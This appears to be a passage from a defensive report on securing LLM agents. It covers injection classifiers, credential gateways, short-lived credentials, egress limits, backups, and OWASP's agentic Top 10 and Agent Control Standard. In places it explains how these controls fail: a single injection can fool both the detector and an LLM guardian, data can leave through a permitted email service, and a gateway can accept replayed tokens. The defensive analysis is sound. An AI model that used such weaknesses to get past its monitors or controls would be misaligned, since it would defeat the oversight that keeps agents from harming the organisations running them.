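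According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Code's default mode now looks for injections in tool results and uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. Two layers make an attack less likely to succeed, but multiplying their failure rates would underestimate the risk if the same convincing text can fool both.

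### Limiting the damage after code runs

A sandbox can contain an attacker's code, but it takes work to set up and can stop an agent from reaching files or services it needs. The attacker's code can also still reach whatever the developer puts inside the sandbox, such as a Docker socket.

Keeping secrets out of the sandbox removes the credential step from the probability example. In Ali and colleagues' design, the agent holds no tool credentials, and the gateway attaches them only after approving a call. An intruder on the agent's machine could still make calls through the gateway, within its rules, but couldn't copy the key for use elsewhere. In the reachability model, this is the same as removing the key from machine A. The drawback is that the gateway is another service to run and a valuable target, as LiteLLM was.

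Some plugins must hold a credential. In *AI Agent Security*, Aleinikov (2026) recommends scoped credentials, which work only for particular actions or data and so limit what a compromised agent can reach.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. An attacker entered LiteLLM's internal tool in October with a key that had leaked in May, and a key that expired after a day would have been useless by then. Short lifetimes require reliable automatic renewal, because applications stop working when renewal fails. They don't help much while an intruder is still on the machine and can request a fresh credential, and an automated attacker may need only minutes. Expiry also limits how long an attacker can replay an earlier request. Ali and colleagues' gateway rejected forged tokens, but it would have accepted an exact copy of an earlier request because its tokens didn't expire and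 it kept no record of used ones. It would also have accepted a token signed with a stolen key.

Outbound network limits control where a compromised machine can connect. If the Langflow server in JADEPUFFER's first campaign had been able to contact only approved addresses, its scheduled task couldn't have connected to the attacker's machine, as it did every 30 minutes. The same limits can stop malware downloads and requests to internal services. The list of approved addresses is difficult to maintain for coding agents because they need public package libraries, which sometimes carry malware. An attacker can also use a permitted service. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an injection that sends out sensitive data in a plausible message from a system that allows email. Its remedy is to check the origin of the data in each tool call as well as the network connection.

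Backups are the last defence against encryption and deletion, but only if the attacker can't reach them. JADEPUFFER's agent used a default password to open a store containing backups. A backup's credentials shouldn't be stored on any machine it protects, and ideally the backup system refuses to delete recent copies, even for an administrator. For LLM applications, the backup should include prompts, settings and any models the company has trained. The company has to pay for extra storage, and restoring a backup doesn't recover changes made after the last copy or undo data theft.

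### What OWASP asks for

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers risks at most of these stages. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* interprets the list as requiring an inventory of agents and their permissions, integrity checks on prompts and plugins, least privilege, and monitoring of agents as they run. Palo Alto sells a product for these tasks, so its summary may favour what the product does.

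The Agent Control Standard covers how to enforce such rules. OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* calls for owners to be able to see what their agents are, what the agents can access, and what they did and why. It also defines hooks, points where an agent platform lets another program apply a safety policy. BriefGlance's *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use* explains that a hook runs when the agent receives input, calls a tool, executes code or stores a memory. A "Guardian Agent" then compares the proposed action with the rules and returns a verdict.

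With a common set of hooks, a company could write a rule once and apply it to agents from several vendors. But the protection depends on the rule and on the guardian, the program that applies it. If the guardian is an LLM that reads the attacker's text, an injection may fool it too. ACS's roadmap on GitHub also leaves some of the most important work, adding support to MCP for denying or modifying an action, until the third stage. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so a product that advertises ACS support may mean either one.

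Neither OWASP's announcement of the standard nor its description of it reports any tests of whether it prevents attacks. The incident data behind OWASP's LLM list helps rank risks, but it doesn't show which remedies work. Ali and colleagues' gateway gives the standard indirect support, because it checks tool calls at the same kind of point as an ACS hook. A direct test would run the same agents with and without the standard against attackers who adapt, then count how many attacks and ordinary tasks it blocked.
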